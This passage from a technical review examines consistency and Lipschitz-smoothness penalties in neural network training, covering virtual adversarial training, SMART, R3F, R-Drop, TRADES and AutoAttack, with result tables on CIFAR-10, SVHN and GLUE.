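| p = 0.999, logits multiplied by 3.14 | 1.57 | 0.0025 | 0.0060 | 0.0012 | 4.4 ε |

In the last row, the quadratic value is nine times smaller than in the first, and the exact maximum is nearly five times smaller, although it takes no larger a perturbation to change the predicted class. Near the boundary, the scaling raises the penalty instead. At p = 0.5, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 while ‖w‖² grows tenfold, so the penalty grows tenfold too. Multiplying the logits therefore lowers the average penalty if most training inputs are far from the boundary, and raises it if many are close.

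In the extreme case, a classifier jumps from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in the other, and F is almost zero at every input off the boundary. The exact maximum still reveals the jump if the boundary lies within ε of the input, but a method based on the slope at the clean input would miss it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also propose averaging 1/λ_max, which makes the effect of confidence worse. With ‖w‖ = 1, an input with p = 0.9 contributes 11 to the sum and an input with p = 0.999 contributes 1,001, so a few very confident predictions can determine the result. The researchers report a strong correlation between their metric and vulnerability to attack in experiments on several datasets. Their theoretical ranking of architectures is less convincing because it relies on upper bounds that can be far from the true values. It places DenseNet, a densely connected image network,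 as the least robust of four. Wei and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, suggest that DenseNet may have the smallest variance of logit gradients in their comparison, which would make it the most robust by this metric.

### When the label cannot change

The true maximum of J does give a guarantee about the predicted class. By Pinsker's inequality, no allowed perturbation can narrow the gap between the top two probabilities by more than √J. Therefore

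if the gap between the top two probabilities exceeds √J, the label cannot change

The bound is close to exact for uncertain predictions and conservative for confident ones. With two classes and a clean prediction of 0.62, it guarantees that the label won't change if J is below 0.0576, and J is 0.0587 for a perturbation that just reaches the decision boundary. With a clean prediction of 0.999, the guarantee holds only for J below 0.996, although J is 3.45 at the boundary.

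A maximum found by a search doesn't provide this guarantee, because the true maximum may be larger. For example, in logistic regression with p = 0.999 and ε‖w‖ = 8, the worst perturbation lowers the logit from 6.9 to −1.1, which reduces the probability to 0.25 and changes the label. J is 5.98 for this perturbation, but one power iteration is equally likely to return the opposite one, for which J is only 0.008. The square root of 0.008 is 0.09, far below the probability gap of 0.998, so anyone who mistook 0.008 for the maximum would wrongly conclude that no perturbation of this size could change the label.

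The quadratic approximation fails in the same way, giving 0.064, whose square root of 0.25 is also well below the gap. Calculating λ_max exactly instead of using the search, as Wei and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because the error comes from using the slope at x to predict behaviour at a distance from x.

A valid certificate needs an upper bound that holds throughout the ball. One way to get it is from a Lipschitz constant L of the logits, with l₂ norms on both sides. The largest eigenvalue of S is at most ½ for any prediction, and it follows that

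J ≤ ½ ‖z − z′‖² ≤ ½ L²ε²

Zhang, Li and colleagues give a related upper bound on λ_max: the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared spectral norm of W (the most W can stretch an input). This bound is too small by a factor of 2. For example, if there are two classes and the two inputs are the logits, W has norm 1 and λ_max is 2p(1 − p), twice the bound. Their list of network components does include the correct factor of 2 for softmax.

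Given such an L, one could compare the possible change in the logits with the gap between them instead of computing J. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a simple version in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If no class's score can change by more than 1 within a radius r of an input, and the correct class leads every other by at least 2 at that input, the classifier is correct everywhere within that radius. Multiplying all the logits by 3 triples both the possible change and the lead, so this test, unlike J, gives the same result after rescaling.

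They also show that such a classifier is possible for real images. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in l∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. So there is a function that is smooth around every training image and classifies all of them correctly, although training may not find it.

### Measured smoothness in trained networks

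Yang and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants for networks trained in different ways. For each test image, they searched the l∞ ball for the perturbed image that maximised

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

and then averaged the results. Here f is the list of scores from which the classifier picks a class. This measure divides by the distance, as a Lipschitz constant should, and uses a true metric on the outputs.

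The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine classes. Accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared gradient of the label loss with respect to the input, and local linearity regularisation penalises deviations of that loss from a straight line.

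| Training method | CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10, Lipschitz constant | Restricted ImageNet, accuracy under attack | Restricted ImageNet, Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 425.7 | 7.9 | 32,229 |
| Gradient regularisation | 21.3 | 28.5 | 62.1 | 887 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 22.1 | 94.7 | 52.6 | 4,796 |
| Adversarial training | 43.5 | 26.2 | 82.3 | 288 |
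| TRADES, weight 1 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 79.9 | 2,145 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 82.3 | 397 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 82.1 | 201 |

The consistency penalty makes these networks smoother, at least by this measure. On both datasets, the constant falls as the weight on the TRADES penalty rises, and the network with the highest weight is the smoothest. If the largest ratio usually occurs at the full radius of 0.031, the scores of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network can change by about 13 in total, and those of the smoothest TRADES network by 0.4. Adversarial training, which has no consistency penalty, also greatly reduces the constant.

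Smoothness and robustness go together in the table, but the constant alone predicts robustness poorly. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with a weight of 1 have almost the same constant, yet TRADES is twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with the same weight has a constant more than twice that of gradient regularisation and is still 18 points more accurate. A network can also be too smooth. With a small network on MNIST, raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 lowered the constant from 7.8 to 2.9 but also lowered accuracy under attack from 96.7% to 93.7%.

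The size of the numbers suggests that f consists of logits. Two lists of probabilities differ by at most 2 in l₁ distance, so at the full radius on CIFAR-10 the ratio could not exceed 65, far below the ordinary network's 426. If f does consist of logits, the constant has the opposite bias to J. Multiplying the logits by 3 triples the constant without changing any decision. Ordinary training tends to produce large logits, and TRADES reduces confidence, so part of the difference between 426 and 13 may come from scale. Yang and colleagues' theorem says that robustness depends on how far the correct class leads relative to the constant, but the table gives only the constant.

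They also trained networks by each method with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the constant of TRADES with a weight of 6 from 13.1 to 8.1, and accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. For adversarial training, the constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6, and accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%. (This contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement that dropout decreases the constant for all methods.) The constant and accuracy under attack again move in opposite directions, as one would expect if smoothness helps.

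All these figures come from single training runs. The measured constants are lower bounds on the true values, because the search for the largest ratio resembles PGD and can miss steep regions. The accuracy figures also rely on PGD attacks, so a network on which gradient searches fail could look both smooth and robust when it is neither.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares a conventionally trained network with one trained to keep its derivatives small, both at least 98% accurate on clean test data. The paper calculates local Lipschitz estimates for input regions of several sizes and tests both networks against PGD attacks at eight l₂ radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The regularised network had consistently smaller estimates and a lower failure rate at every radius. This agrees with the broad pattern in Yang and colleagues' results, but two networks are too few to show how closely robustness follows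 the local Lipschitz constant.

### Penalising the Lipschitz ratio directly

Terjék replaces the fixed-radius divergence with an explicit penalty on the ratio:

max( 0, d(f(x), f(x + r)) / ‖r‖ − K )

Here d is a chosen distance between outputs and K is the largest ratio that goes unpenalised. The method finds the direction of r with the power iteration used in virtual adversarial training, but draws its length at random, so the penalty applies at many distances instead of one fixed radius. The distance d can also be a true metric, though the search still checks only a sample of the ratios.

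Terjék compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images. Virtual adversarial training with a fixed radius of 8 reached a test accuracy of 82.5%. The explicit version reached 83.5%, using the mean squared difference between logits, lengths drawn between 1 and 10, and K set to zero. Terjék calls the gain "not very significant". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by distance, because the divergence and the radius changed too. The baseline was also weak, since Miyato and colleagues had reported 86.9% with the same kind of network and number of labels.

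The explicit penalty matters more where the theory requires a specific Lipschitz constant, as in the Wasserstein GAN. There, one network generates images and another, the critic, scores real and generated ones. The critic's scores estimate the distance between the two sets of images only if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Earlier attempts to penalise the ratio for randomly chosen pairs of inputs had worked only on toy problems. Terjék searched for the pairs instead, which made training stable on CIFAR-10, and the generated images scored well on standard measures of quality. The norm of the critic's gradient settled at about 5, although the penalty applied to every ratio above 1.

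## Does the penalty improve accuracy on ordinary data?

A network can become smoother without becoming more accurate, so the penalty's effect on clean test data has to be measured separately. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues compared virtual adversarial training with ordinary training and with a penalty on random perturbations. The random penalty serves as a control, separating the benefit of penalising disagreement at all from the added benefit of searching for the worst perturbation.

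### Random and worst-case noise on images

The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. The networks in the last four rows also trained on thousands of unlabeled images.

| Training set | No penalty | Random perturbations | Worst-case perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
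| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | not reported | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | not reported | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 18.56 | 14.87 |

When every training example is labeled, both penalties reduce the error rate, and the worst-case penalty reduces it more. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the random penalty prevents 37 mistakes and the worst-case penalty prevents 86. These differences are larger than the variation between runs. On MNIST, the worst-case penalty slightly outperforms adversarial training with the true labels, which has an error rate of 0.71% when its perturbations are limited to an l₂ ball.

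Searching for the worst-case perturbation makes the biggest difference when labels are very scarce. With 100 labelled digits, the random penalty produces five times as many errors as the worst-case penalty, but with 1,000 the difference is within the variation between runs.

Miyato and colleagues tuned the radius separately for each method. For MNIST with all labels, they tried radii up to 50 for random perturbations and up to 5 for worst-case ones. A larger radius could partly make up for random perturbations missing the directions to which the network is sensitive. But a random perturbation of length 50 changes each of the 784 pixels by about 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The random penalty still gave lower accuracy than the worst-case penalty, even when averaged over nine perturbations.

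This control used unstructured noise, and random changes that resemble real variation are harder to beat. When Miyato and colleagues added small shifts and mirror-image flips to their training images, the error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels fell to 11.4%. Sajjadi and colleagues had reached 11.3% with random rotations, stretches and similar transformations. The claim in the 2017 paper that virtual adversarial training outperformed all the listed methods on CIFAR-10 conflicts with the paper's own table. On SVHN, Laine and Aila's two random methods had error rates of 4.8% and 4.4%, against 5.4% for virtual adversarial training. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the groups used different training procedures, but they show that a consistency penalty can work well without a search if the random perturbations are realistic.

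### Adding an entropy term

The lowest error rates in the 2017 paper come from adding another term to the loss, the entropy of the clean prediction:

average of −Σ p log p over labelled and unlabelled inputs

Minimising entropy makes predictions more confident, since the entropy is 0.33 for a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and 0.67 for (0.6, 0.4). With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the first logit is −p(1 − p) times the first logit minus the second, where p is the probability of the first class. For (0.6, 0.4), that is −0.24 × 0.405 = −0.097. Training therefore raises the logit of the more probable class, even when that class is wrong.

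Like the consistency penalty, the entropy term relies on the assumption that class boundaries avoid dense regions of data. The two terms penalize different violations of it. A network that predicts (0.6, 0.4) throughout a cluster of images has high entropy there but no consistency penalty. A network that jumps from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99) between neighbouring images in the middle of a cluster has low entropy at every image but a large consistency penalty. Both terms are small when the predictions are confident and the boundary runs through a region with few images. Where two classes overlap in a dense region, minimizing these terms can make the network confidently wrong about one of the classes.

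On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, adding the entropy term to virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate from 14.2% to 13.2% without shifts and flips, and from 11.4% to 10.6% with them. On SVHN it removed more than a quarter of the errors, lowering the rate from 5.8% to 4.3% without this augmentation and from 5.4% to 3.9% with it. The best results quoted for virtual adversarial training therefore usually include the entropy term.

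### A re-test on equal terms

Miyato and colleagues didn't report how a network trained only on the few labelled images would have performed, so their results don't show how much the unlabelled images helped. Oliver, Odena and colleagues made that comparison in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). They re-implemented several methods with the same 28-layer network and optimiser, and ran 1,000 trials to find the best settings for each method, including training on labelled images alone.

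| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Consistency under random perturbations | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| Virtual adversarial training with entropy term | 13.13 | 5.35 |

The figures are again percentages of test images misclassified. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's own confident predictions as true labels. Mean Teacher is a consistency method that takes its target prediction from an average of the network's earlier weights.

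Virtual adversarial training removes about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10 and more than half on SVHN. It beats random perturbations on both datasets, but on SVHN it only ties with Mean Teacher, which makes its target more stable instead of searching for a worst perturbation. The entropy term lowers the error rate by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN, less than the 1.0 and 1.5 points that Miyato and colleagues found.

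Earlier papers had reported larger benefits from unlabelled images. Laine and Aila reported that their random-perturbation method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. In the re-test, the same method cut it from 20.3% to 16.4%. The networks differed, but a poorly tuned baseline probably accounts for much of the original 22-point reduction.

Oliver and colleagues also varied the number of labels. On SVHN, the accuracy of virtual adversarial training stayed nearly constant as the number of labels fell, while the random-perturbation method became less accurate. This agrees with the results for 100 labelled digits. The methods' accuracies converged as the number of labels grew.

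Other methods reached the same accuracy. A larger network with strong regularisation and data augmentation had an error rate of 13.4% on CIFAR-10 after training on the 4,000 labelled images alone. Oliver and colleagues concede that comparing different networks is unfair, and present this result only as an indication of the accuracy possible with labelled data alone. They also tested pre-training, using the standard network. They trained it first on labelled ImageNet photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error rate was 12.1%, lower than with any of the methods in the table. Many ImageNet classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, but removing the 252 most similar ones raised the error rate only to 12.9%. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't help convincingly with house numbers, which look different from ImageNet photographs.

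Unlabelled images can also reduce accuracy. Oliver and colleagues trained networks to distinguish six kinds of animal, using unlabelled images from four CIFAR-10 classes, and varied how many of those four classes were among the six animals. When few were, adding the unlabelled images could make a network less accurate than training on labels alone. A photograph of a lorry belongs to none of the six classes, but the penalty still pushes the network to give the same prediction when the photograph is perturbed. They kept the settings they had found for matching classes, so further tuning might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

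Tuning is difficult when labels are scarce. Oliver and colleagues chose settings for CIFAR-10 using 5,000 labelled validation images, but trained on only 4,000 labelled images. By their calculation, estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled images. Virtual adversarial training depends heavily on the radius ε, and a validation set of realistic size may be too small to find the best value.

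### SMART and its ablation

Language models are usually pre-trained, the approach that did best on CIFAR-10 in the re-test. To see whether a consistency penalty still helps when a pre-trained network learns a new task, Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks. They used BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and RoBERTa-large, with 356 million, both small by current standards.

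Two of the tasks involve judging how one sentence relates to another. In RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, the network predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first. In MNLI, which has 393,000, it also predicts whether the second contradicts the first. With BERT-base, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI. With RoBERTa-large, it raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% on RTE and from 90.2% to 91.1% on MNLI.

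SMART's loss contains both a consistency penalty and a proximal term, which compares the current network's predictions on clean inputs with those made using an average of its earlier weights. Any gain from the proximal term should not be credited to the consistency penalty. Jiang and colleagues removed the two terms one at a time from the BERT-base version.

| Task | BERT | SMART | Without consistency penalty | Without proximal term |
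|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST (is the review positive?) | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC (do the sentences mean the same?) | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

(The MRPC figures match the F1 scores in the paper's main results, although the ablation labels them as accuracy.)

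Most of the accuracy gain on MNLI comes from the consistency penalty, which adds 0.9 points on its own. The proximal term alone adds 0.3, and the two together add 1.1. The test set has about 10,000 sentence pairs, so removing the penalty and keeping the proximal term means roughly 80 fewer correct answers. The ablation doesn't report the spread between runs, but the penalty also adds more than the proximal term on every other task.

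The RTE results are much harder to interpret. The consistency penalty alone adds 7.7 points, but the proximal term alone adds 7.3, and using both is no better than using the penalty alone. The ablation therefore doesn't show that the gain is specific to the penalty. The difference between the two single-term scores, 71.2 and 70.8, is one sentence pair, since the test set has fewer than 300. Either term may prevent the same failure in fine-tuning, or the BERT baseline may have been unusually low.

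Later results suggest that the original baseline was low. Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi (2021), in *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization*, re-ran both methods with the same BERT-base network and averaged five runs. On the same RTE examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached 69.3% and SMART reached 70.8%. The SMART result is close to the original, but the gain over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.5. On the separate RTE test set of 3,000 pairs, SMART scored 68.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 67.9%.

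As with images, learning from related labelled data helped more than the penalty. Jiang and colleagues report that a BERT-base network first trained on several GLUE tasks together reached 79.1% on RTE without SMART and 81.2% with it. They also fine-tuned jointly trained networks on different amounts of data from SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI. SMART raised accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7% with 549 examples, and from 91.5% to 91.6% with all 549,367.

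The gain was larger on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs designed to be hard for language models. RoBERTa-large scored 51.9% after training on ANLI alone, and 56.9% with SMART. Jiang and colleagues took the first score from an earlier paper, so differences in fine-tuning may account for some of the five-point gain.

### How large is SMART's penalty?

SMART's radius of 10⁻⁵ keeps its penalty very small. With two classes, the largest J is about

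p(1 − p)Δ²

where Δ is the most that a perturbation can change the gap between the two logits. In BERT-base, each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so a text of 50 tokens has 38,400 entries. Suppose that changing an entry by one unit changes the logit gap by 0.026 on average. A perturbation that moves every entry by 10⁻⁵ in the most harmful direction then changes the gap by 0.01. If the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1), J is 0.09 × 0.0001 = 0.000009.

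Jiang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of up to 5, which raises its contribution to 0.000045. The label loss for the same input is 0.105 if the prediction is correct, more than 2,000 times as large. The assumed sensitivity could easily be wrong, but even if the network were ten times as sensitive, the penalty would contribute only 0.0045, about 4% of the label loss.

Pereira and colleagues also illustrate how small the perturbations are. In a network trained with SMART, the similarity between the embeddings of "country" and "nation" was 0.2991 before SMART's perturbation and 0.2992 after it.

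Dropout may explain how such a small penalty could improve accuracy on MNLI by almost a point. During training, dropout normally switches off a new random set of units for each forward pass, so the clean and perturbed predictions can differ even when r is zero. If the different sets of units change the logit gap by 0.2, J is 0.0036, or 400 times its value for the perturbation alone. The penalty would then mainly train the network to be consistent under dropout.

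SMART's published algorithm doesn't specify whether the two passes drop the same units. SMART uses dropout in the task-specific layers, at a rate of 0.3 for MNLI, 0.05 for CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 0.1 for the other tasks. A run that dropped the same units in both passes would separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of dropout.

### Random noise in place of the search

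*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced R3F, which keeps SMART's symmetrised divergence but replaces the search with random noise. A variant, R4F, also rescales the weights of the final classification layers so that these layers can't magnify differences between their inputs.

R3F's noise has a scale of 10⁻⁵, the same as SMART's radius. But random changes to 38,400 entries mostly cancel, so under the assumptions above they typically change the logit gap by only 0.00005. J is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far too small to influence training at any weight that Aghajanyan and colleagues tried. If R3F's penalty has any effect, it therefore most likely reduces disagreement caused by dropout, which was applied at a rate of 0.1 during training.

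Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on GLUE with ten random seeds per task. On MRPC, median accuracy was 84.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 89.1% with longer training and a corrected optimiser, and 91.2% with R3F. Longer training and the corrected optimiser achieved over two thirds of the total gain, so here too the measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline.

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) describes R3F and R4F as matching or exceeding SMART, but its results fit "matching" better. The best R3F and SMART runs both reach 91.1% accuracy on MNLI. R3F is slightly ahead on CoLA, at 71.2 against 70.6, and on SST, at 97.0% against 96.9%. On RTE it reached about 88.5%, well below the 92.0% that Jiang and colleagues reported for SMART. SMART also has the higher median on SST, at 96.6% against 96.2%. The best SMART figures were taken from the original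 SMART paper, not from new runs, so they may reflect a different amount of tuning. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) nonetheless cites R3F as having outperformed SMART and leaves SMART out of its own comparisons.

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to the network keeping more of the general knowledge it learned in pre-training. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST, froze it, and trained only a new final layer for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F gave the best results on all six, and both consistently beat SMART. When they fine-tuned a multilingual network and tested it in 15 languages, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F. In summarisation, R3F raised the score for word overlap with a reference summary only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but from 24.2 to 30.3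 on Reddit posts.

Pereira and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between random noise and SMART, because they ran every method themselves on BERT-base. They added the noise either to the embeddings or to one of the first three layers, chosen at random for each batch.

| Method | GLUE average, development data | GLUE average, test data | MNLI, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 81.1 | 84.2 |
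| SMART | 84.9 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Random noise in embeddings | 84.9 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Random noise in layers 1 to 3 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 85.5 |

All three penalties improve the average by roughly half a point, and the search has no visible advantage over random noise. Fine-tuning took an average of 87 minutes per task with random noise, 111 with SMART and 70 without a penalty. Pereira and colleagues write SMART's loss without the proximal term, so the comparison appears to isolate the two consistency penalties.

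The random and worst-case perturbations in this comparison differed in size, though. In one version of the layer noise, the largest entry was always 2, which is 200,000 times SMART's radius. Larger perturbations made SMART less accurate, so each method may have used a size that suited it. The three methods' average scores are also so close that new runs could change their order.

### Dropout as the only perturbation

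*R-Drop* (2021) passes the same unperturbed input through the network twice, with different units switched off each time. The loss includes the KL divergence between the two predictions in both directions. Dropout affects both passes, so there is no clean prediction to use as a target.

The penalty is meant to reduce a mismatch between training and use. Dropout trains many thinned-out versions of a network, but the finished network uses all its units, with their outputs scaled down to compensate. *R-AT* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2022) illustrates the benefit of consistency with a network of three hidden units. If the output is the same whichever unit is missing, all three units must contribute equally. The full network, with each contribution scaled by 2/3, then gives exactly the same output as the thinned-out versions. In real networks, the thinned-out versions agree only approximately, and perfect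 agreement in this example would make the units redundant.

R-AT combines this idea with adversarial training. It perturbs the embeddings once, using the gradient of the label loss, and runs the perturbed input through the network twice with different units switched off. The loss is the sum of the label losses for both passes and half the symmetrised KL divergence between the two predictions. Both predictions come from the same perturbed input, so the divergence term, too, measures consistency only under dropout.

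Ni and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on four text-classification datasets, two in English and two in Chinese. The table gives the average accuracy over the four datasets, with five runs for each.

| Network | Dropout alone | R-Drop | R-AT without KL term | R-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 70.68 | 71.20 | 71.60 | 72.95 |
| Convolutional | 72.15 | 72.39 | 72.82 | 73.14 |
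| Recurrent with attention | 73.40 | 73.35 | 73.96 | 74.52 |

R-Drop's effect ranges from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 0.05, so the penalty does little for these networks on unperturbed text. Applying the same kind of penalty to adversarial inputs adds 1.35, 0.32 and 0.56 points. Most of the 1.35-point gain comes from one Chinese dataset of long texts, where the recurrent network's accuracy rises from 51.3% to 54.4%. In a separate test on film reviews, a third pass through the network made almost no difference.

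On the GLUE test data, R-AT raised BERT-base's average score from 78.3 to 79.6. FreeLB, an adversarial training method with several search steps and no consistency penalty, reached 79.4. The GLUE results don't include R-AT without its KL penalty, so the penalty's share of the 1.3-point gain is unknown.

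## Does the penalty protect a classifier against attack?

An attacker who can shift every input by up to ε finds a classifier wrong in two kinds of case. Sometimes it already misclassifies the clean input, and the attacker need do nothing. Sometimes it is right, but its decision boundary passes within ε of the input, so a small shift carries the input across. Zhang and colleagues built TRADES on this split:

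robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker can make it misclassify. Boundary error equals natural accuracy minus robust accuracy.

In a toy problem of alternating strips, the classifier that follows the strips has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, while the one that always answers "positive" has a natural error of ½ and a boundary error of 0. Robust error is the sum of the two, so the classifier that follows the strips has the lower natural error but the higher robust error.

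### From an error rate to a loss

Both errors are counts of mistakes, so they have no gradient that an optimiser can use. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound them with smoother quantities. Their theorem covers two-class problems, where the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the network's single score f(x) is the predicted class. It uses a loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0).

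If a decision boundary lies within ε of x, some allowed x′ has a score that is zero or of the opposite sign. Then f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for that x′. The average of the largest such φ is therefore at least the boundary error. A standard result about losses of this kind bounds the natural error, and together they give

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( average φ(f(x)y) − φ* ) + average of max φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ )

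R* is the lowest natural error any classifier can have, and φ* is the lowest possible average of φ. The function ψ depends on φ, and for the hinge loss ψ(a) = a. In words, a classifier has a low robust error if it fits the labels well and its score keeps the same sign, by a good margin, throughout the ball around each input.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that some distribution of data comes arbitrarily close to it. The bound can still be loose for a particular dataset. When they trained a network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3, the robust error was about 0.6% and the bound was about 1.2%. The gap is very small in absolute terms, as they say, but the bound was about twice the error.

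A classifier with more than two classes has no single score whose sign could flip, so Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a loss between the two lists of probabilities. They call this extension a heuristic. They also drop ψ⁻¹ and rely on the penalty weight to compensate.

The average KL divergence can be small even when the boundary error is large. If a perturbation moves a two-class prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The theorem therefore motivates the KL version of TRADES but provides no guarantee for it. The cross-entropy between the original and perturbed predictions is at least log 2 = 0.693 whenever the predicted class changes, so the step of the proof that fails for KL holds for cross-entropy. Even with cross-entropy, the proof needs the true maximum over the ball, which a search may not find.

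### The effect of the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different penalty weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031. The boundary error in the last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Penalty weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
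| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 31.1 |

As the theory intends, the penalty cuts boundary error by more than half, but natural error doubles. The trade-off worsens as the weight increases. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, robust accuracy rises by about four points for each point of natural accuracy lost. Between 1 and 5 it rises by about one, and in the last step in the table, from 3 to 5, it rises by one point for every two lost. On the handwritten digits of MNIST at a radius of 0.1, increasing the weight over the same full range raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

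Their main experiments used a wider 34-layer network. This is how it compared with other training methods under the same 20-step attack.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with random noise | 94.64 | 0.15 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 95.34 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

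A network trained with stability training classifies 15 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, a robust accuracy of 0.15%. The random noise used in training mostly misses the few directions to which the network is sensitive, so the network stays sensitive to them and the attacker finds them. Stability training was meant to resist everyday distortions, not attacks. The worst-case search is essential for resisting attack, though it wasn't for ordinary accuracy.

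Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of the stronger TRADES network only to 56.43%. It scored above 81% under two older attacks, C&W and L-BFGS, but those figures overstate its robustness. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, so a network should be judged by its lowest figure.

Zhang and colleagues also entered their method, TRADES, in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which tested each entry against the five best attacks, with access only to the entry's predicted labels. TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions. Fooling it took perturbations 11.41% larger on average than fooling the runner-up. The result is useful evidence because other people chose the attacks, but an attacker who can't see the network's weights is much weaker than one who can.

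### TRADES under AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because PGD often overstates robustness. One reason is that PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when large logits push the predicted probability of the correct class close to 1. For one published defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

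Croce and Hein therefore add an attack that climbs a ratio:

−( z_y − largest other logit ) / ( largest logit − third-largest logit )

Multiplying the logits by any positive constant leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, one with cross-entropy as its loss and the other with a ratio of this kind. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

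The wide TRADES network (84.92% natural accuracy) scored 53.10% against the ratio attack alone, so its accuracy under the full ensemble is at most 53.10%, at least 3.5 points below the published 56.61%. This drop is modest for the field. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and found a lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight.

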